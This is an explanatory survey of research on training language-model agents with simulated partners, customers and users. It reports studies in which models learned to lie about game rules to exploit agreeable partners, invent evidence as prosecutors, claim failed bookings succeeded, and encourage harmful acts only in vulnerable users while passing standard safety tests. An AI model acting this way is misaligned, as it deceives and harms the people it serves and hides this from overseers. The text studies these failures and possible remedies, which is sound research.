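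The discount factor in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.9, well above ⅔, so impatience doesn't explain the result. The learner's partner was a copy of itself, which cooperated some of the time but did not reliably punish defection. Defecting earns more against such a partner, so each update makes both copies defect more. Once both defect, cooperating alone earns 0 instead of 1, so neither copy has a reason to resume cooperating. Mutual defection can arise this way without bad intentions or a reward for harming others.

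Piche and colleagues then rewarded each agent for the sum of both players' points. In Trust-and-Split, these cooperators averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents got 50.6. The calculation for unconditional defectors predicts this kind of yielding. A cooperator and a greedy agent together earned about 68 points, more than the 55 that two greedy agents earn, so yielding raised the total that the cooperators had learned to maximise. Each cooperator also gave up 10 points a round by not being greedy in return.

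### Rewarding kindness only to those who deserve it

A better reward would weight the partner's payoff heavily when the partner is cooperative, and little or negatively when it isn't. Advantage Alignment, which credits each action with A₁ + wA₂, does roughly this. The weight w in round t is

w(t) = βg · Σ_{k<t} g^(t−k) · A₁(k)

Here A₁(k) is the learner's advantage in round k, or how much better than expected its action turned out, and β is a constant the designer sets. Recent rounds count for more. Piche and colleagues set β = 0.5 and g = 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the learner's advantage was 1 in the last round and 0 before that, w = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.4. If it was −1 instead, w ≈ −0.4.

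The designer has to choose β carefully. With β near 0, the models became greedy as before. Piche and colleagues found that when β was too high, agents could raise their credit by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. An agent could then earn credit for hurting its partner in a game where it had already done badly, which is close to rewarding spite.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, with eight random seeds in each game. The models also practised against earlier versions of themselves in half of their games. The table gives average points per round, with the points of the agent named first on the left:

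| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent with greedy agent | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Unconditional cooperator with greedy agent | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with another | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent with greedy agent | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with unconditional cooperator | 134.0 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |

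The new agents earned much more with each other than greedy agents earned with each other, and they lost little to greedy opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they averaged 2.96 of a possible 3 points with each other, and lost to a constant defector only because they cooperated in the first round. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

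The bottom row of the table is less encouraging. The agents exploited partners who always cooperate, as a learner that maximizes only its own points should. They treated partners well if those partners could retaliate and somewhat worse if they couldn't, which is better than greed but is reciprocity rather than care.

The method was also unreliable. In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds ended up greedy. Piche and colleagues also used the same settings to train Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, and it began producing malformed output in all three attempts. Removing the practice against earlier versions made the agents greedy in Split No-Comm, where they averaged 82.7. Training also requires a measure of how well the partner is doing, which is easy to get when the designer can count a simulated partner's points but much harder when the partner is a simulated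 customer with no score.

### Frozen partners that can adapt

In the games above, both sides learned. Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against a frozen partner, GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its partner, and the gap between them kept growing.

The learner did this partly by lying about the rules. In one type of exchange, GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the learner held scissors. The learner asserted that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, then told GPT-OSS-120B to ask for fewer, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed. Piche and colleagues noticed that GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether its partner might be deceiving it. Training against GPT-5 nano, a commercial model, went much the same way, with exploitation starting after about 150 steps,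 but the cost limited them to a single run.

When the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, new learners trained with the ordinary method couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate. The learner's reward was its own points in both experiments, so whether it learned to cooperate or defraud depended only on the partner's character. This is the clearest evidence so far that a developer can teach an agent to cheat just by giving it an agreeable partner.

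The assistants that developers ask to play customers also tend to be agreeable. This matters less in most customer service tasks than in Trust-and-Split, because the agent earns its reward by solving the customer's problem. It matters when the agent's reward conflicts with the customer's interests, such as when a sales agent gets more reward for selling at a higher price.

Weis and colleagues found something similar with a partner that adapted skilfully. They froze the model that had learned to find the best response to each random partner, then trained a new model against it. The new model learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperating the other player's best response while keeping an unfair share of the proceeds. The frozen model was vulnerable because it still adapted within each game, so the new model could steer it by controlling what it adapted to.

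When Weis and colleagues then trained two extortionists together, each pressured the other to cooperate more, and the updates gradually reinforced this until both cooperated. Agents also learned to cooperate without hand-arranged stages when they played half their games against another learner and half against random fixed partners. Agents that met only another learner ended up defecting. So did agents that were told at the start what sort of partner they had, which suggests that learning to cooperate depends on having to infer the partner's character.

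These agents also pursued only their own points, so the cooperation they reached was instrumental. Single-agent training can't fully reproduce this process, because the second stage requires both sides to change. A developer could still freeze the trained cooperators and use them as partners, as Piche and colleagues did, but would first need a multi-agent training run to produce them.

### Scripted characters and rewards for progress

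Matrix games include the partner's payoffs in their rules, but a story can let an agent harm characters without any effect on its reward. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and others released in 2023, measures how an agent treats scripted characters in 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. A single agent plays through each story by choosing from a list of actions, and earns points and achievements for progress. Annotations record whether each action involves lying, stealing, killing or other violations, whether it gives the player power, and whether it lowers other characters' well-being. These annotations don't affect the agent's reward unless the designer adds them to it.

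Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the main comparison on ten of the games. They trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each game for 50,000 steps and scored its harmful acts on a scale where an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Share of possible points | Ethical violations | Lowering others' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
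| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 177 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered equally by a classifier | 15.6% | 100 | 102 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9% | 95 | 96 |

The agent trained for points more than doubled the random agent's score but committed 62% more violations. Trespassing nearly doubled, killing rose by 62%, and lying by 42%. Some of the increase may come from longer games, because an agent that makes progress may face more decisions and the benchmark adds up violations over a whole playthrough. The stories also affect the result, since one of the ten games is *Undercover Agent*, where some deception is probably part of the role.

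Pan and others' artificial conscience uses a language model to judge each action during training, and subtracts a penalty from the action's estimated value when the judged harm exceeds a threshold. It removed most of the extra violations and lowered the agent's score by only about 7%. The score would have dropped much more if most of the harm had been necessary for progress. The agent trained only for points seems to have harmed characters mainly because nothing discouraged it, which fits indifference better than hostility.

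Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to correct agents without retraining them. They trained classifiers to recognise each kind of violation, then mixed the classifier's preferences with the trained agent's:

new policy = (1 − α) × agent's policy + α × classifier's policy

With α = 0.5, violations fell to about the level of random play, but the agent lost nearly half its points. With α = 1, the classifier chose every action and the score was no better than random. Correcting conduct after training therefore lowered the score much more than penalising it during training did, at least with this method.

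Steering agents away from killing and physical harm tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because the alternative to a serious wrong in the stories is often a milder one. When Mujtaba and colleagues instead used the classifiers to encourage violations in agents trained with the artificial conscience, deception, killing and intentional harm rose almost to the levels of agents trained for points alone.

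Harming a scripted character in MACHIAVELLI has bad consequences for the agent only where the story's author wrote them in. In this respect the characters resemble unconditional cooperators more than tit-for-tat players, though an author can also write a character who takes revenge in a later chapter. A designer who trains agents on such stories therefore relies on the author's sense of justice, or on a separate judge, to penalize harm.

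### What hostile partners teach

Simulated partners can also be enemies. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a simplified New York City in which 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 "Red" agents tried to persuade them to go past advertising billboards. The Blue agents could ask others for directions but didn't know who was Red. All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

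Sinha and colleagues trained both sides over ten rounds, so this was multi-agent training, although each side's model stayed fixed while the agents walked around the city. After every simulation, a larger model helped turn the recorded journeys into examples of desirable and undesirable behaviour, and training made each side more likely to produce the desirable kind. Blue was trained to arrive without seeing billboards, and Red to exploit Blue's remaining weaknesses.

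The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the tenth round. The share that passed at least one billboard was lowest in the eighth round, at 70.7%, so the safest Blue model was not the most successful one. Blue agents also became more willing to accept good directions from other Blue agents, so hostile partners had not simply made them suspicious of everyone.

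The Blue agents were much better at rejecting a single piece of bad advice than at resisting repeated manipulation. In every round they turned down more than 90% of the Red agents' suggestions to go to a billboard, but 84.6% of the Blue agents that refused at first later fell for the manipulation. Blue agents passed a billboard 56.6% of the time when they met one Red agent and 94.8% of the time when they had several such encounters. The Red agents' most common successful tactic was to steer the same Blue agent repeatedly.

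Some of these numbers exaggerate Red's influence. Sinha and colleagues counted any visit to a billboard as a success for Red, even when the agent had wandered there on its own. Lost agents also have more time to meet Red agents, so repeated contact may be partly a result of failure as well as a cause. But the gap between refusing bad advice and avoiding its effects is too wide for these problems to fully explain. The gap matters for training because a reward for refusing each harmful suggestion would have corrected little in these agents.

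The experiment shows less about whether hostile partners make an agent hostile. Blue agents couldn't punish Red agents, and nothing in their training rewarded harming anyone, so they had nothing to gain from spite. Red agents were trained only to mislead strangers, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test how they would treat a stranger when misleading one brought no benefit.

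## When simulated customers, voters and users give the reward

In the matrix games and the simulated city, designers computed the reward from facts such as points earned or a destination reached. Selling, campaigning and giving advice have no built-in score, so developers can let the simulated person supply one. The agent then earns reward when a customer buys, a voter picks its candidate or a user gives a thumbs up. This setup does not require a rival.

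An opponent in a zero-sum game loses whenever the agent wins, but a customer may be happy with a purchase. Pleasing people often means helping them, so this kind of reward favours harm only when a person's reaction doesn't match what is good for them. Suppose a simulated customer buys a watch case 50% of the time after an accurate description, and 56% of the time after a description that invents a silicone lining. A seller rewarded for purchases gets more reward by inventing the lining. The simulation ends at the purchase, so the customer's annoyance when the case arrives doesn't reduce the seller's reward.

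Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list several reasons why user feedback can be a poor measure of what is good. People like to hear that they are right. They rate a conversation before its effects on their lives appear. They cannot see everything an assistant does, such as whether a booking went through. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

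### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (Batu El and James Zou, Stanford University, October 2025; in the programme of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML) tests what happens when an audience's choices drive training. In each of three arenas, a language model writes a short message from a real text: a sales pitch from an Amazon description of an electronic product, a campaign statement from a political candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. The model is told to be persuasive and stay faithful to the source.

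GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays all 20 personas in the audience. The personas come from a dataset of character profiles, and the published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered Shakespearean actor. For each source text, the model in training writes two messages, and every persona comments on both and picks one.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the message that most personas chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other message. Text feedback adds training to predict what each persona said about the two messages, since the comments may show which parts of a pitch worked. Neither message can damage the other, so a spiteful motive would not help the model earn reward here.

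They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,024 texts per arena and tested them on another 1,024. They measured the gain by having each trained model compete with its untrained version for the simulated audience's votes. In the table, a gain of 5 means the trained model won 55% of the time. The other rows give the percentage of messages with each fault. "RFT" stands for rejection fine-tuning and "TF" for text feedback.

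| | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TF | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** gain | – | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Elections:** gain | – | 2.4 | 3.0 | – | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| **Social media:** gain | – | 5.4 | 7.5 | – | 2.8 | 2.4 |
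| Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Most faults became more common, but unevenly. With text feedback, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts but fell by more than a quarter in Llama's. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading although they sold hardly any better. Models trained with text feedback won slightly more votes on average than those trained with rejection fine-tuning, and neither method consistently made models less honest than the other.

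The abstract's best-known figures combine results from different columns of this table. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported beside it comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour, come from one model trained one way.

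Some of the percentage increases also start from low counts. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation under rejection fine-tuning is from about 9 pitches to about 15.

GPT-4o judged each message by answering a yes-or-no question about it, and El and Zou averaged three runs. The questions are fairly crude. The disinformation question is whether a message contains numbers that the source lacks, so it catches a post that changes "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80 but misses false claims without numbers. The populism question is whether a message uses charged phrases such as "take back", which some voters would not consider a fault. When El and Zou checked 20 messages per question by hand, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o, although it missed four of the ten messages that they thought encouraged unsafe acts.

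They then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18% respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The agent's learned behavior therefore depends partly on how the designer describes the audience.

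The gains carried over to people. In 925 choices by paid participants, the product description from Llama trained with text feedback beat the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. The participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, but they did not buy anything. El and Zou did not test whether the false details attracted participants, and they note that real people may know enough to penalize them.

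### Why small advantages accumulate

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of drift in models trained on human preferences. It proves that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers. Training can select such answers even if the model produces them only occasionally.

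The arithmetic is easy to follow for a method that keeps the better of two drafts. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts contain an invented detail, and a draft with one beats an honest draft 60% of the time. If p is the share of drafts with inventions, the share among the winners is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 this is 11.8%, a rise that would look minor in an experiment. If the model learned to match the winners exactly in each round, the share would exceed 50% after 12 rounds. Further training would push it towards 100%, since nothing in the formula favours honesty.

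Longer training has larger effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. A larger, frozen model played a juror. After each of three speeches, the juror gave its probability of convicting, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the total rise in that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented evidence.

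Against a sceptical juror who started at 10%, the four-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the probability by an average of 0.49 at first and 0.86 after 100 training steps. Over those steps, it went from inventing about one piece of evidence per game to more than six. By then, nearly every game against the sceptical juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games against a juror who started at 50%. The more resistant juror thus produced more dishonesty, because it resisted persuasion in general instead of checking the facts.

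Some of the fabrications were probably not deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, the models wrongly said yes more often as training progressed. Even after the models were taught to recognise fabrications with near-perfect accuracy, they used dishonest and coercive tactics almost as often. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

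A penalty can make that distinction. When Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic in a game, both models used fewer than half as many of these tactics. Their persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, compared with at least three-quarters under the original reward. The best compromise combined the penalty with instructions about acceptable tactics and examples of persuasion without dishonesty or coercion, written by a stronger model. The examples alone helped at first, but training on the juror's belief removed much of their effect. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) also combines a reward for success with a penalty for deception. Such penalties require a judge who knows the facts, which simulated customers and jurors often do not.

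A client's choices can encourage deception even when the agent's weights don't change. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts from a simulated client that saw only their public claims. The bidders lied in at least 80% of sessions, even without explicit permission to deceive. After a session, each bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions allowed deception, one Qwen model's share of contracts rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often.

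### Learning whom to manipulate

The simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* judged messages written for everyone. An assistant in a private conversation can adapt to the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues studied this in November 2024 with four kinds of simulated conversation:

- A user of a therapy chatbot feels tempted by drugs, violence or theft and wants encouragement.
- A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool, which the user can't see, returns an error.
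- A user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time and, after trying it, rates the assistant according to how it went.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion.

The developers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its maker had trained to be safe and which almost always behaved well outside the third setting. Language models played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, the developers trained the model towards the conversations with especially positive ratings and away from those with especially negative ones.

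Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, agree with extreme political views and leave out the risks of harmful acts. In the booking conversations, it learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, also behaved much worse after training.

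Every user in these runs would reward bad conduct, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, while those whose descriptions implied independence rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the other 98% properly.

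Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice and a vulnerable 2% prefer encouragement, and each user gives 1 point for the response they prefer and 0 for the other. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, one that encourages everyone averages 0.02, and one that tells the groups apart averages 1. Harming only the vulnerable users more often raises the reward, however small their group is. Varied users teach an assistant whom it can flatter, much as varied partners in a social dilemma teach a learner whom it can exploit. The effect did not depend on describing the users as gullible.

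Several remedies did little or made matters worse:

- Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, but it improved scores on safety benchmarks.
- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked in some settings. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to notice.
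- Existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity often found no difference between the harmful models and the original. With 2% of users manipulable, any difference disappeared, because few test questions resemble the conversations that trigger the behaviour.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. Training on a person's approval can shape an agent's professed concern for that person as well as how it acts, so such concern is poor evidence that the agent cares about them.

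The experiments show what a model can learn from such a reward when some users react as the designers specified, but not how many real users react that way. Williams and colleagues wrote the users' instructions, ran no tests with real people and call the third setting unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result matters if a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers.

Later work makes that more plausible. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that even a small proportion of biased users substantially reduced a model's honesty. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates and reports of users whose delusions grew while an assistant kept affirming them. These cases involve real users, but such reports can't show that the training reward was the cause.

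Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found that many models can target vulnerable people without further training. They gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the same model did not recommend without the instruction. For example, an assistant that normally advised a traveller to take a $420 refund had to promote a $150 voucher. Fourteen models pushed the option, and 12 used a customer's distress or shortage of money as an argument for it. Among the nine open-weight models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of such arguments by 10.4 percentage points more than saying money was no issue. Distress raised it by 6.7 points, while having nobody to talk to made no difference and admitting ignorance slightly lowered it. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the option. Most of the other models already show this behaviour,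 so a sales reward could reinforce it.

### Rewarding the goal instead of the reaction

An assistance game changes what the simulated person contributes to training. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal θ that only the human knows at first. The two policies together earn

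J = E[ Σ_t g^(t−1) · R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ) ]

where s_t is the state in round t, h_t and a_t are the human's and the assistant's actions, g is the discount factor, and E averages over possible goals and events. The human's words and actions are evidence about θ, and their approval earns nothing by itself. With a fixed simulated human, this is again a single-agent problem, and θ is a hidden part of the state.

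This gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. Suppose a traveller wants either the cheapest or the fastest ticket. The right ticket earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and asking loses 1 but always gets a true answer. If the assistant thinks one option has probability p of being right, booking it immediately scores 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, while asking first scores 9. It should therefore ask unless it is more than 95% sure. If its reward were instead the traveller's rating of its first reply, and travellers preferred a confident booking to a question, it would learn never to ask.

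Earlier experiments with assistance games had only a few possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the block-building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human sees the blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both gain a point for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake. With standard reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong.

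AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero by predicting the goal separately from choosing actions. A neural network learns to predict what the finished house will look like and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare plans. The choice of simulated human also matters. Simulated humans that only maximised reward built much faster than people do, and those that only imitated recorded players built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and built at about the same speed as people.

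With that simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of each house. The human's actions fell from 245 to 179, and slightly more of the house got finished. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed others. It got no reward for deferring to the player, but corrections were still useful to it because they are good evidence about the blueprint.

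A small change to the reward could spoil this. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, to give it a clearer signal. They warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Its reward would still depend on the human's blueprint, but it would get no reward for blocks the human placed correctly.

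### One simulated person, two lessons

The failed booking shows how much the choice of reward matters. Suppose a simulated traveller gives a thumbs up after hearing that the booking succeeded and a thumbs down after hearing about an error. If the assistant admits the error, the traveller finds another ticket 80% of the time, but if it lies, the traveller has no ticket.

| Assistant's answer | Reward for a thumbs up | Reward for the traveller having a ticket |
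|---|---|---|
| Says the booking succeeded | 1 | 0 |
| Admits the error | 0 | 0.8 |

The traveller behaves identically under both rewards, but one teaches the assistant to lie and the other to tell the truth.

The rewards also put different pressure on an agent that already cares about people. Suppose encouraging a user to take a drug earns a thumbs up, r = 1, and lowers the user's welfare by 2, while discouraging it leaves both at 0. An agent that pursues r + αW, where W is the user's welfare, gets 1 − 2α from encouraging the user, so it discourages the drug only if α is above ½. That agent earns less reward, and training may weaken its care as a result. If the reward is the user's welfare itself, the agent pursues (1 + α)W and discourages the drug whenever α is above −1. Rewarding the user's welfare can therefore preserve care, although selfish and mildly spiteful agents earn the same reward.

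An assistance game also protects only the person whose goal defines the reward. If the designer replaces θ with a company's sales target, the assistant in Jiang and colleagues' example has good reason to talk the traveller out of $270. A designer who wants the assistant to treat the traveller well must include the traveller's interests in the reward.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* found that small assistants rewarded by the simulated user's own feedback met more items on a checklist of good answers than assistants rewarded by an outside judge, and took much less computation to train. The better answers are unsurprising if, for most requests, the answers that satisfy users are also good ones. But a checklist of answer quality would probably miss an assistant that misled only a few users.

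As a compromise, *RLHS* (2025) shows the evaluator a simulation of what happens after the conversation before asking for feedback. In three consultancy tasks, models trained this way were much more useful to the people they advised than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The reward is still the evaluator's reaction, but a better-informed one. The method helps only as far as the simulation predicts the consequences, and the paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss long causal chains.

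### Where the goal comes from

A designer can know a simulated person's goal because the designer writes it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to language models by giving a simulated user a task and having another model judge whether the assistant completed it. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user. An assistant that fooled the user would still fail the tests.

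Some training already works roughly this way. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, gave the judge, but not the assistant, a summary of what the simulated user wanted. They tested the assistants with 283 real people. The assistant that had practised on a model merely told to act like a user beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no real improvement. The assistant that had practised on a simulator trained on real users' messages won 58% of the time. The judge and its instructions were the same in both cases, so even a reward based on the user's goal taught little of use when the simulated user expressed that goal unrealistically.

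*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) prepares the assistant for this mismatch by giving it an imperfect internal model of the user that differs from the simulator it faces. The mismatch also affects training on reactions. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a finding that simulated customers voice half as much resistance as real people who decide not to buy.

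Outside the simulation, the developer doesn't know θ. Companies can collect thumbs up and purchases almost for free, but these show people's reactions rather than their interests. A stated request isn't quite the same as the person's interest either. If the designer of the therapy conversations had written the user's goal as getting support for taking the drug tonight, an assistance game would have rewarded the same encouragement that a thumbs up did.

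*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection. Assistance games assume that a person has a utility function, a consistent ranking of outcomes, for the assistant to discover. The assistant is uncertain which utility function the person has, but not whether they have one. An assistant may also change the circumstances in which people formed their preferences, and its earlier inferences may then no longer apply. A defender can reply that a rough account of someone's goals is still a better target than their momentary approval. This is easiest to accept where the goal is easy to check, as in programming, and hardest for someone in debt or grief, whose interests may become clear only months after the conversation.

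## Does conduct learned with simulated agents carry over?

No one is hurt when a model lies to a simulated patient, or helped when it is patient with a simulated customer, so the training matters because of what the model does later. Its conduct could carry over to another game, to tasks unlike anything in the training, or to dealings with real people. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't establish the next, because a new game changes the payoffs but still looks like a game, an unrelated task doesn't look like a game, and a real person can be hurt. There is the most evidence about other games and the least about real people.

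### An agent that followed its partner

It can be hard to predict what an agent will learn from its partners. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. Its training partner was an expert bot with a fixed policy that always visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot, and usually got the order right at the first attempt.

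Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent observed its rewards turning negative, so it had the information it needed to leave the bot and explore, but it kept following and accumulated more negative reward. An agent moving at random would usually have finished with a score of 0 or 1.

During training, following the partner earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order, because the partner was an expert that visited them in that order. Shah and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but its behaviour fits a goal that nobody intended. The agent learned to use its partner as a guide, not to help or harm it. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent only among trustworthy characters, hoping to make it kind, might end up with one that is merely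 gullible.

An agent can also keep a habit it learned against simulated enemies after those enemies are gone. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent earned reward for collecting apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into them. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, and then played for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on, but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, didn't have this problem.

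The agent had a preference for shields, not hostility toward the monsters, and short episodes gave training little chance to correct that preference. Developers who train agents among rivals could reduce the risk of such leftover preferences by including situations in which the rivals have gone.

### Other games

Tennant and colleagues trained a small language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma with several moral rewards, then tested it on four other two-player games. They gave the moves new labels and had the model play an opponent that moved at random. They measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available in a game and the reward the model earned.

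The models that had learned not to betray cooperators kept this rule almost perfectly in every game, and still mostly answered defection with defection. The models rewarded for both players' total points did less well. They went on cooperating almost unconditionally, even in Iterated Defective Coordination, where the highest total requires defection, and so lowered the total they had been trained to raise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always raises the total, and Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models learned a bias towards cooperating instead of the aim of raising the total. The models may also have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account.

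Other tests suggest that the carry-over was partly a habit tied to particular words. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the models could not adjust. When they used the original labels in unrelated prompts with no payoffs, the models tended to choose as they had in the Prisoner's Dilemma, especially if the prompt mentioned a game. The new labels, "action3" and "action4", also kept the cooperative move first, so a model that had only learned to prefer the lower number would seem to have kept its moral conduct. That preference can't explain why some models treated cooperators and defectors differently, so the rule against betrayal is the more convincing case of carry-over.

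Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a much bigger jump in *You Only Align Once*. They began with the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five, whose members discuss each move and then vote. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. A team that defects alone gains 6 while the other loses 6, and three of the ten rounds count for more. A strong model, Kimi-K2, played 10,000 simulated games. Hsing and colleagues kept the passages in which it cooperated and argued for the common good, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to reproduce them. The smaller model learned by imitation, with no reward from its partners.

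The trained model was then moved, without further training, to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents on a grid need both sugar and spice to survive. Some agents use up sugar quickly and others spice, so neighbours can keep each other alive by trading, but either side can break a trade agreement. The same prompt cast every agent as a self-interested exploiter. Agents that used the trained model completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for agents that used the original model. Among agents that used the trained model, 85% of deaths were from old age rather than starvation, compared with 13% among the others.

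The agents clearly still cooperated in a very different game, even under a prompt that pushed against it. But trading is also the best way to stay alive in Sugarscape, so a shrewd and entirely selfish agent would trade too, especially with neighbours as reliable as these, since every trained agent lived among other trained agents. Hsing and colleagues infer a cooperative disposition partly from the agents' ratings of their own moral leaning. These started at −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1 and rose by only 0.046 in the trained agents.

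The model had also learned to persuade others. When one trained model joined four untrained teammates in the Red-Black Game, the team cooperated in 62.2% of rounds instead of 24.8%. When the trained model could announce its vote without giving reasons, the team cooperated in 38%. Persuading others to cooperate is valuable, but a model could use the same skill for other ends.

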